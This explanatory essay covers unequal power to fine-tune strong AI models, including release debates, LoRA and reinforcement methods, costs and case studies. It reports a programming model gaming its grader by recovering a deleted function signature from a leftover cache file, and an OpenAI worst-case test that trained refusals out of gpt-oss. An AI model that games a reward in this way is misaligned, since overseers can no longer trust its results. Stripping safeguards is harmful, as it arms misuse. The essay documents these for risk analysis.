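# Fine-tuning of powerful AI models by large companies and governments, and the risk of uneven advantage

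## What is the worry about unequal power to fine-tune a strong model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on new data or rewards to make it better suited to a particular purpose. The worry is that a few companies or governments could fine-tune a very strong model while everyone else has to use it unmodified, and that this would give those few an advantage nobody else could match or check.

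The worry is that an army, a ministry or a very large technology company could fine-tune its own copy of a very powerful model while others could only query the original. On a smaller scale, this is an ordinary business advantage. Suppose two insurers use the same model. One can only send it questions over the internet, such as whether a claim looks fraudulent. The other has a copy and trains it further on thirty years of its own claims files, rewarding verdicts that later investigation confirmed, or verdicts that saved the company money. After a few weeks, the second insurer has a model that no one else has, and neither its competitor nor its customers can easily find out what it now does.

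### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. GPT-2, a language model from the American company OpenAI, has 1.5 billion weights, and pretraining set their values. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company used the text of 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes, to train the model only to predict the next word from the words before it. This training adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions so that the right words become a little more probable. Because the text was so varied, learning to predict it also gave the model some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions.

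Fine-tuning continues a model's training from where it stopped, using material chosen for a purpose. The model it starts from is called the base model, whatever training that model has already had. OpenAI gave the harmless example of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could then write reviews for a given star rating and type of product. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each, OpenAI reported in November 2019. Reinforcement fine-tuning, now common, uses a scoring rule instead of a set of texts. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In every case, the fine-tuned model's owner starts with all the base model's abilities and pays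 only for the additional training.

### Levels of access

How much of this a person can do depends on where the weights are kept. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six degrees of openness, from fully closed ones, whose existence the developer may keep secret, to fully open ones, which come with their training data and code. Four positions matter most for fine-tuning.

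| Position | What the user can do | What limits the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window or programming interface | Send inputs and read outputs | The developer's filters, logs and terms of use |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Supply examples or a scoring rule; the host's computers do the training | The host's choice of models and methods; the host keeps the weights |
| Downloaded weights | Run, study and retrain the model, and remove its safeguards | Hardware, skill, data and the licence |
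| The developer's internal version | All of this, on models that may be newer and less restricted | The developer's own rules |

The largest step is from hosted fine-tuning to downloaded weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model on somebody else's computers, the host can watch what the customer does and close the account. Somebody with the weights has full access and can run and retrain the model without the developer's restrictions. Such a user can weaken or disable safety controls, as Solaiman points out, and the developer will find any misuse hard to trace.

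Outsiders' access to a model also determines what they can learn about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for independent testers who examine leading models for dangerous abilities: black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (a partial view of the values inside the model) and white-box, which includes fine-tuning. Testers often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks, and a tester confined to the public version may never see the model's full abilities, because the safeguards hide them. So an outsider who cannot fine-tune a model will have trouble even estimating what fine-tuning would add.

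The internal version is the hardest of the four to describe. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues write in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers routinely experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune base models into variants that are difficult to track. They call their comparison of internal and public systems speculative because so little about the internal ones is public. Some details have since become public. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Everybody could use Claude Fable 5, but a weaker model answered when its filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure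 providers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing security or biomedical work could apply for the successor to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills. These programmes concern what the model will answer and for whom, and a customer can have this access without the power to retrain the model.

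### The argument in five premises

People can take the worry seriously without believing that anyone has sinister intentions. It rests on five claims, each of which could be false independently of the others.

1. **Some model is, or soon will be, very powerful.** The claim is that the model is strong enough for an edge in using it to matter between large firms or between states. Work that would otherwise need scarce experts is evidence for it: in Anthropic's testing, Axios reported, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. A long levelling-off in what models can do would weaken the claim.

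2. **Few can modify it.** This is a question of fact about who holds which weights and which models the hosts let customers fine-tune. If the best downloadable model trails the best private one by a few months, the few are less privileged than they look. A lag of several years, or a lag that keeps growing, would bear the claim out.

3. **Modification adds much.** People in this debate take this for granted more often than they test it. The useful evidence compares a fine-tuned model with its own base model on the same tasks, after somebody has made an honest effort to get good results from the base model by careful instructions alone. Large gains that last would support the premise. It would suffer if the next general model, with no special training, regularly overtook last year's expensively tuned one.

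4. **The owner can turn the gain into power that others cannot check.** A better fraud detector makes money. It becomes power of the alarming sort only if no competitor, court, regulator or electorate can answer it. A lead that feeds on itself, with good models helping to build better ones, would be strong evidence. Leads that rivals close within months would count against the premise, and so would gains that run into slower things such as factories, laboratory work and soldiers.

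5. **Wider access would prevent this.** Here one would look for cases in which the release of weights let others catch up with the leaders or defend themselves against them. Evidence that release leaves rich actors as far ahead as before, or that it arms attackers sooner than defenders, would tell against it.

The fifth claim, about the remedy, does not follow from the others. Someone can fully agree that exclusive access, where one actor or a small group can use what nobody else can obtain, is dangerous, and still oppose release because they expect terrorists to use downloadable weights effectively.

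### Two complaints that sound alike

The worry is that even if everybody can download a strong model, only rich actors can exploit it fully. People often confuse this with a different complaint, that developers withhold the model and so most people never get it. A hospital with the model and two graphics cards can do less than a bank with the same model, a data centre, a research team and millions of private records. Solaiman pointed out early on that ordinary computers are unlikely to run large and powerful models, so the right to download one does not give everyone full access.

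The complaints concern two different gaps. The model gap is the difference between the best base models that two actors can obtain. The adaptation gap is the difference in what they can add to the same base model by fine-tuning. In an invented example, a developer's private model completes 75 of 100 tasks, and the best model available to outsiders completes 60. Fine-tuning adds ten tasks for an actor with money and data, and two for an actor with little of either. The developer reaches 85 and the poor outsider 62, so the difference is 23, of which 15 is model gap and 8 is adaptation gap. If the developer then releases its private model to everyone, the outsider reaches 77 and the difference falls to 8. Further releases can't reduce that difference because the developer has nothing left to release, but cheap computing power, shared data or staff training might.

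Releasing a model's weights can even widen the adaptation gap. A rich company that previously had the same hosted access as everyone else can now fine-tune the model in its own data centre. Conversely, a developer that offers generous hosted fine-tuning at low prices may narrow the gap among its customers while keeping the weights and its own lead. A claim that "open models" solve the problem, or fail to, is therefore hard to assess without knowing which problem the speaker means.

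### The quarrel over GPT-2

Both complaints were made in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks tiny. On 14 February OpenAI published its results but released only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce what it had withheld. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000, which would shut out small organisations but hardly trouble a foreign power trying to sway an election. Defenders, meanwhile, would lack the tool they needed. Howard still saw merit in a delay, and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please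 Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), was sure that it should. He allowed that secrecy might suit destructive weapons, but argued that deceptive tools lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, had built a copy at Brown University and published its weights. In the company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse. But they had been watching public forums, where amateurs talk, so their finding did not cover the foreign powers that Howard was more worried about.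 They acknowledged that state-backed groups are much harder to observe and that several governments had experimented with language models.

### Howard's essay of July 2023

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is the fullest early statement of this worry. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models. The standards would be enforced either by a public authority or by requiring licences to deploy such models and perhaps to develop them. One of the white paper's authors helped Howard strengthen his critique.

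Howard argues that a general-purpose AI model, like a computer or a pen, can serve any purpose, so its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee can get it only by keeping people away from the model and letting them use a narrow service built on top of it, as ChatGPT was built on GPT-4. The people inside the company still have the model itself, and Howard holds that they have far more power than the service's users. A rule meant to make AI safe would thus divide the world into those with the full model and those with only limited access to it.

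In this argument, fine-tuning is one of the insiders' tools. They can also read activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, and study and alter the weights directly. Howard notes in a footnote that in July 2023 customers could fine-tune or see the activations of only older, weaker commercial models, and that no major commercial model came with its weights. OpenAI planned to offer some of these features for GPT-4, but its own staff would have had a head start of more than a year by the time it did.

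The head start would matter more if it grew, and Howard expects it to, because good models help to build better ones. They write training examples, explain the reasoning behind answers and improve the training process, so whoever has full access builds the next model faster. Customers' use of a product also yields data that improves it, which draws in more customers. In 2023 this was mostly extrapolation, but it now has more support. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "very active role" of the company's Claude model in designing its successor, and OpenAI's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected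 public release. These are predictions from a small group, though one close to the work.

Howard thinks that anyone who cares about money or power would try to get full access to strong models if they were denied it. Weights are just numbers that can be copied for free, so a thief could get them through bribery or blackmail. A large company or a state could train its own model, for something like the $100 million that GPT-4 may have cost. People who can do neither would seek positions in the companies that own the models or in the government offices that decide who may have them, and a licensing board could become the most powerful body in the world. Howard thinks the result would be a society of "haves" and "have-nots", with the have-nots limited to what the safe services allow. He adds that differences in power this large have always ended in violence.

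That last claim is too strong. American courts broke up Standard Oil peacefully, and most extensions of the vote in Britain came by Act of Parliament. The argument also has an internal tension. Howard insists that nobody can contain the weights, and his list of "haves" includes organised crime and everyone who downloads a stolen copy. If he is right, a few companies will not keep the model to themselves for long, and the losers will mainly be law-abiding people and those with poor connections. They would have a real grievance, but this is different from rule by a small group, which is less of a danger the easier the weights are to steal.

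The essay contains little about how much fine-tuning adds, which is the point that matters most for fine-tuning. It mentions one paper in which fine-tuned models could solve hard problems with a small fraction of the weights that general models need. This helps an outsider with a small free model at least as much as it helps an insider with a large secret one.

Howard's essay opposes licensing, but its argument also applies to companies that keep their models private by choice. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-4's weights in July 2023, though no licensing law required it to. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the company had used the model internally for six months before the public saw it. Defeating the white paper would therefore have left the division between insiders and customers unchanged. Howard's own proposals partly address this. He wanted support for open-source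 models, rules on risky uses of AI, and a duty to disclose when somebody connects it to sensitive infrastructure. He thought that if everybody had the full model, there would be many more defenders than attackers. He also made his whole case conditional on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and allowed that if it stopped well short of that, licensing would at worst give some companies a comfortable market.

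*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes the opposite view, proposing that access should narrow as a model's capability and potential for harm increase, and should depend on demonstrated safety. Modest models for education could have open weights, while frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, would go only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, and nobody could download them. Howard would see this as a plan that favours the "haves". But someone could accept everything he says about the power of insiders and still prefer tiered access, if they think a single attacker with a frontier model could do more damage than any number of defenders with the same model could prevent.

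## How does fine-tuning work, and what does it cost?

Fine-tuning, like pretraining, adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of training data, in the direction that would have improved the result. Methods differ in how they measure success, how many weights they adjust and how much data they use. These choices also determine the cost, which for a very large model can range from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions.

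### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method uses prompts paired with good answers: a claims file, for instance, and the verdict that an experienced assessor wrote on it. The model predicts the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all n tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token the assessor wrote. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the correction goes to tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability.

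Supervised fine-tuning is good at teaching format, tone, vocabulary and routine procedure, and it can add facts if the examples repeat them often enough. But it trains the model to imitate the examples, so the loss does not reward a verdict better than the assessor's, and it penalises a correct verdict that is worded differently. A model trained to copy a stronger model's answers may learn its style without gaining its ability. Researchers already disagreed about how serious this problem was when *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the techniques that were making fine-tuning cheaper.

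### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits how much of the model can change, and works with either examples or rewards. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Only B and A, together called the adapter, change during training. The dimension they share, called the rank, limits how many independent patterns of change the correction can contain. A 7,168 by 7,168 matrix has about 51.4 million weights. At rank 16, B has 7,168 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 7,168, for a total of 229,376 trainable numbers, or about 0.45% of the original number of weights.

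Surprisingly, such a small correction is often enough. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapter covered all the model's layers. It fell behind on larger datasets as the adapter ran out of capacity. As a rule of thumb, the adapter should have more trainable weights than there are bits of information to learn, and text holds at most about one bit per token for a model that already predicts text well. An adapter 0.45% the size of a trillion-weight model would have 4.5 billion weights, more than enough for a billion tokens of company records but far too few for a trillion tokens of new text.

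Although the two methods can score equally, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that they change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. Adapters also do not always use their full capacity. According to *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), standard training leaves their effective rank far below the rank the user set, so the count of 4.5 billion is optimistic.

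### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no model answers, only a way to score the ones the model produces. Training raises the quantity

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to task x, and E is the average over tasks and over the model's own attempts. The second term is a penalty for drift. It compares π, the model in training, with π₀, a frozen copy of the starting model, by averaging log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the new model's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was contributes 2.3. The person running the training chooses β. With a high β the model stays close to its old behaviour, and with a low one it goes wherever the rewards lead.

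Suppose the insurer's model writes 16 verdicts on the same claim, and later investigation confirms four of them. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct verdict is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the claim. The tasks therefore have to be ones the model gets right only some of the time, and they have to get harder as it improves. The American company Cursor faced this problem when it used this method to train Composer 2.5, a programming model. Once the model could solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks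 as it had for the previous version.

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. One test gives the model many attempts at each problem and counts a success if any attempt works. If training raises the average score but not this best-of-many score, the model has mostly learned to produce its good answers more often. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that both scores rose for the earlier Composer 2. Cursor was measuring its own product, in a field where tests can check the answers, but the result counts against the view that reinforcement learning can only make existing abilities more reliable.

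The method's main weakness is that the model learns to do what the grader rewards, even when the grader's author intended something else. For some of Composer 2.5's tasks, the company deleted a feature from a working program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. In one of these tasks, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered the deleted function's signature from it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer 2, said that "RL is really good at encouraging cheating". Similarly, an insurer that rewarded a model for refusing claims, because refusals save money, would get a model that is good at refusing claims.

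Reinforcement learning needs to store little new information in a model's weights. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Thinking Machines Lab calculated that the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, yielded about 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of parameters in a small adapter. In the lab's experiments on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also describes LoRA as surprisingly competitive for reinforcement learning.

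### Continued pretraining

The most extensive method, continued pretraining, trains the model to predict text again, using billions or trillions of tokens from the owner's field, and usually updates every weight. It can give a model broad knowledge of a language, a science or a huge private archive, which a few thousand examples cannot. It does not by itself teach the model to carry out tasks, so the owner normally follows it with supervised or reinforcement training.

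The best starting point for fine-tuning is an unfinished checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved before the end of pretraining. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. They then train the model to follow instructions. Material added before this point is learned along with the rest of the pretraining data. Anyone who starts from the finished model has to raise the learning rate again, which disturbs what the model learned last, and then repeat some of the later training. Developers have all their own checkpoints, but outsiders have only those that a developer publishes or shares with a client. An outsider who has only the final weights is therefore at a disadvantage to the developer's staff.

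Cursor's Composer 2 shows how the stages fit together. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of which are active for any one token. It continued pretraining the model on a mix of mostly computer code, first in stretches of 32,000 tokens and then of 256,000. Next, it trained the model briefly on supervised examples, and then began reinforcement learning. Cursor had tested this plan on a smaller Qwen model, giving three versions different amounts of continued pretraining and then identical reinforcement learning runs. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning reached higher rewards after it.

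### Catastrophic forgetting

All four methods can damage abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, and a loss computed only on insurance claims doesn't measure the model's French or arithmetic. Training can therefore make changes that improve the model's performance on claims but worsen its other skills.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures forgetting in BERT, a small and old language model, as it learned several language tasks one after another. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because the model had learned more to begin with. Frontier models have far more capacity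 and may behave differently, but the trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining earlier ones also appears in larger models.

Owners can reduce the damage by mixing general text into the new data, penalising drift from the original model, or training only an adapter. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier skills kept accuracy on the old material at 65.9%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary LoRA, but made learning slower or weaker. Detecting lost skills also requires a wide range of tests, and a small firm that tests only its own task may never discover the loss.

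### The cost of a run on a trillion-weight model

A good estimate of the computing for full training is

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Making a prediction takes two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes about four more, for a total of about six. LoRA skips most of the work of correcting the frozen matrices, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of that total.

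A model much like Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active per token. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens, several thousand books' worth, takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs roughly 130 hours. That speed is a fair assumption for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. It is about 40% of the 9.89 × 10¹⁴ peak that the research group Epoch AI uses to convert operations into dollars. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in early November 2026, so the run costs about $520. One trillion tokens cost a thousand times as much, $520,000, and occupy 1,000 chips for five and a half days.

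The difficulty is fitting the model in memory. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 2 terabytes before training. Full training usually also stores, for each weight, a correction, a more precise copy and two running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes. An H200, the H100's successor, holds 141 gigabytes. Loading the model therefore takes 15 chips, which in practice means two servers of eight chips each. Full training takes at least 114 chips, or 15 servers. LoRA needs the extra storage only for its adapter, about 72 gigabytes in this example, so it can just about fit on the two servers.

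| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, before working space | About 2.1 terabytes | About 16 terabytes |
| H200 servers, eight chips each | 2 | 15 |
| Rent on demand, at $4.61 per chip-hour | About $74 an hour | About $550 an hour |
| Purchase, servers only | $640,000 to $840,000 | $4.8 million to $6.3 million |

The purchase prices assume $320,000 to $420,000 per server, an estimate that the consultancy IntuitionLabs quoted in 2026. Few people would buy the machines for one run, since renting them costs less.

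Rental prices change, however. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that an H100 cost $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and about $2.80 two years later, with some rental terms sold out from February 2026. The newest chips have become more expensive. Sarı found a median price of $5.45 an hour for the latest generation in November 2026, compared with $2.12 in October 2024. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the price of using a finished model fell over 2026. This weakens the case for a firm to train its own model if it could make do with an unmodified one.

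### Why reinforcement costs more

The formula covers only training on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the text one token at a time, and chips do this much less efficiently than they train. Suppose a firm has 10,000 tasks and the model attempts each 16 times, using 100,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 16 billion tokens. By the formula, training on them takes about 2,100 chip-hours and costs $8,400. Generating them takes a third as many operations, but if the chips run at a tenth of their training speed, it adds 7,100 chip-hours and $28,000. The firm spends about $36,000 in total and gets at most 160,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, or 20 kilobytes of information.

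Longer attempts need more computation. An attempt at a long programming task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the formula leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. Each attempt also needs an environment to run in. For Composer 2, Cursor gave each attempt its own virtual computer with tools, files and, if necessary, a browser, in clusters that could each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. It ran separate systems for training, generating attempts, hosting the environments and testing the results, spread across several regions of the world. When no program can grade the outcome, the developer has to wait for an investigation, a laboratory result or an expert's opinion.

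Fine-tuning another company's model can cost more than training that model did. Lee Robinson of Cursor said, as Digital Applied (2026) quotes him, that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its additional training made up 85% of the total. Synopticon Research estimates that training Kimi K2.5 cost $8.8 million and Cursor's work on top of it cost $26 million to $35 million. The $8.8 million is plausible, because the formula and November's rents give about $8 million for the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to pretrain the earlier Kimi K2. The estimate for Cursor's work is exactly three to four times the base figure, so it probably comes from Robinson's ratio rather than from financial records. By the same reasoning, the extra training in Composer 2.5 would come to about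 $50 million, though all these numbers are rough.

### Who has the inputs

Computing is one of several things a fine-tuner needs, and actors differ more in the others. The table describes typical cases.

| Input | Individual | Mid-sized firm | Large company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A gaming card or a few rented hours | A few rented servers | Own data centres or long contracts | Money for large clusters, but often foreign suppliers |
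| Private data | Personal files | Years of records from one trade | Records and daily use by millions of customers | Tax, health, military and intelligence records, which the law may keep apart |
| Task environments and graders | Public collections | Tests built around its own work | Large simulated workplaces; customers' reactions as scores | Exercises, simulators and secret outcomes, few of them ready for automatic scoring |
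| Skilled staff | Spare time and free guides | A handful of engineers or a contractor | Whole research teams | Some specialists, many contractors |
| Security | Personal precautions | Ordinary company protection | Dedicated teams | Classified networks, which slow the work |

A modest fine-tuning run is cheap. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, lets anyone repeat the Thinking Machines experiments with free software. An individual can rent a gaming graphics card for about 50 cents an hour and train an adapter for a model with eight billion weights. Chan and colleagues cite a compression method that cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. They also expected groups to pool computers over slow connections or merge models that each member had trained separately, so a hospital that cannot afford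 a big run alone may be able to share one.

Renting thousands of chips at once is harder. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared finding capacity in early 2026 to booking seats on "the last flight out", and in Sarı's index only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of those for the newer B300 had confirmed stock in November. A company with its own data centre does not have to compete for rented chips. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which has a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. That cluster would finish the trillion-token run in eight minutes if the work could be divided perfectly, which it cannot.

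Private data and graders are scarcer still, because no supplier sells them. Both insurers in the earlier example could pay for ten billion tokens of training, about $5,200 at November's rental prices, but only one has thirty years of claims with the outcome of each investigation attached. Cursor could build its tests from its engineers' real coding sessions and train the model against a working copy of the product. Such an advantage grows with use, and a rival cannot quickly overcome it by spending money.

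Skill matters most in large runs, where small errors can ruin training. Cursor's engineers found that a fast approximation of division in their low-precision arithmetic made training break down after about a hundred steps, though it did no harm elsewhere in the program. Dzhulgakov spent several months helping Cursor with its infrastructure. A small firm running a standard LoRA recipe will meet few such problems, but one that wants to copy Composer needs people whom the leading laboratories are also trying to hire.

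States can pay for almost any of this. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, trained from scratch on about 8.5 trillion tokens as part of a national effort at "Sovereign AI". By the formula, its final run would cost about $4.6 million at November's rents, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. That is a small item in a national budget. A ministry is more likely to lack engineers and records clean enough to train on than money. It can hire a developer to make up the shortfall. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* describes the French company's service for training on private data, and lists two Singaporean state bodies and the European Space Agency as partners.

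Security is easy to leave out of the budget. A fine-tuned model may reproduce parts of the private data it learned from, and anyone who steals the weights also gets the benefit of the work that went into its graders and environments. Large runs create many copies of the weights to guard. Composer 2's training run sent updated weights to clusters in the United States and Europe, and Fireworks AI ran the machines that generated the attempts. With LoRA, if the base model is open, a thief needs only the adapter, which is about 9 gigabytes in the trillion-weight example and fits on a memory stick.

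## How much has fine-tuning improved a model for its owner?

An adapter on a memory stick is worth stealing only if it makes the base model much better at something. Published results vary widely on how much fine-tuning helps. In 2026 Cursor brought an open-weight model close to the best closed models at programming, but in 2023 a general model beat Bloomberg's new specialised finance model on most public tests. Few owners publish a fair comparison with the base model, so the meaning of a reported gain depends heavily on the baseline used.

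### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a determined group could make the model, since anybody can retrain a model they have downloaded. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. A mid-sized company or a government agency might fit that description, though few terrorists would, so the study is the best published test of what a well-funded owner gets from fine-tuning.

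The team, all at OpenAI, used the company's own reinforcement learning system. They first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which a player must find text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. They compared the results with those of o3, a strong closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

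In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below it on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though in some cases by less than the margin of error. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made extra training data to address that weakness.

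Most of the improvement in biology came from giving the model a browser and stopping its refusals. The released model had scored zero on one test because it would not answer, so its later score, which was higher than that of human experts, mostly reflects the removal of a safeguard. A developer with an unrestricted internal version would have had that part of the gain before any specialist training.

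Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and several ways of choosing the best of many attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse could not raise its scores, and browsing helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures were general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on the general skills involved, which left little for further fine-tuning to improve.

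OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" level of danger in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The comparison with other open-weight models is lopsided, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. They also say their own effort may have fallen short because they used small datasets and simple tools, and their examples included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They did not try further pretraining on biology, and doubted it would bring quick gains, since OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on more biological text than gpt-oss but did no better on the biology tests.

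OpenAI's test is also limited by the seven-figure budget it gave its hypothetical attacker. Synopticon Research estimated that Cursor's work on Composer 2 cost $26 million to $35 million. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should state their assumptions about an attacker's money, skill, organisation and time before they test. OpenAI stated the money and skill but gave no time horizon, and it did not test the case of a state programme that had collected data for three years.

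### A model for proteins

The same month, OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) described a much larger success, achieved with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing, using a model called GPT-4b micro. OpenAI made the model by further training a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and data on three-dimensional structure. For many proteins, it added descriptions, related sequences and known interaction partners, so that a scientist could prompt the model for a protein with particular properties.

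Retro wanted better versions of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. The natural versions convert fewer than 0.1% of cells. One of them, SOX2, is a chain of 317 amino acids, which has far more possible variants than a laboratory could test. Retro's scientists asked the model for new designs and tested them in human skin cells. More than 30% of its SOX2 designs outperformed the natural protein at switching on markers of stem cells, while older methods typically succeed less than 10% of the time. For another factor, KLF4, nearly half the designs worked, compared with one in 19 in an earlier attempt by experts. The best combinations raised expression of these markers more than 50-fold.

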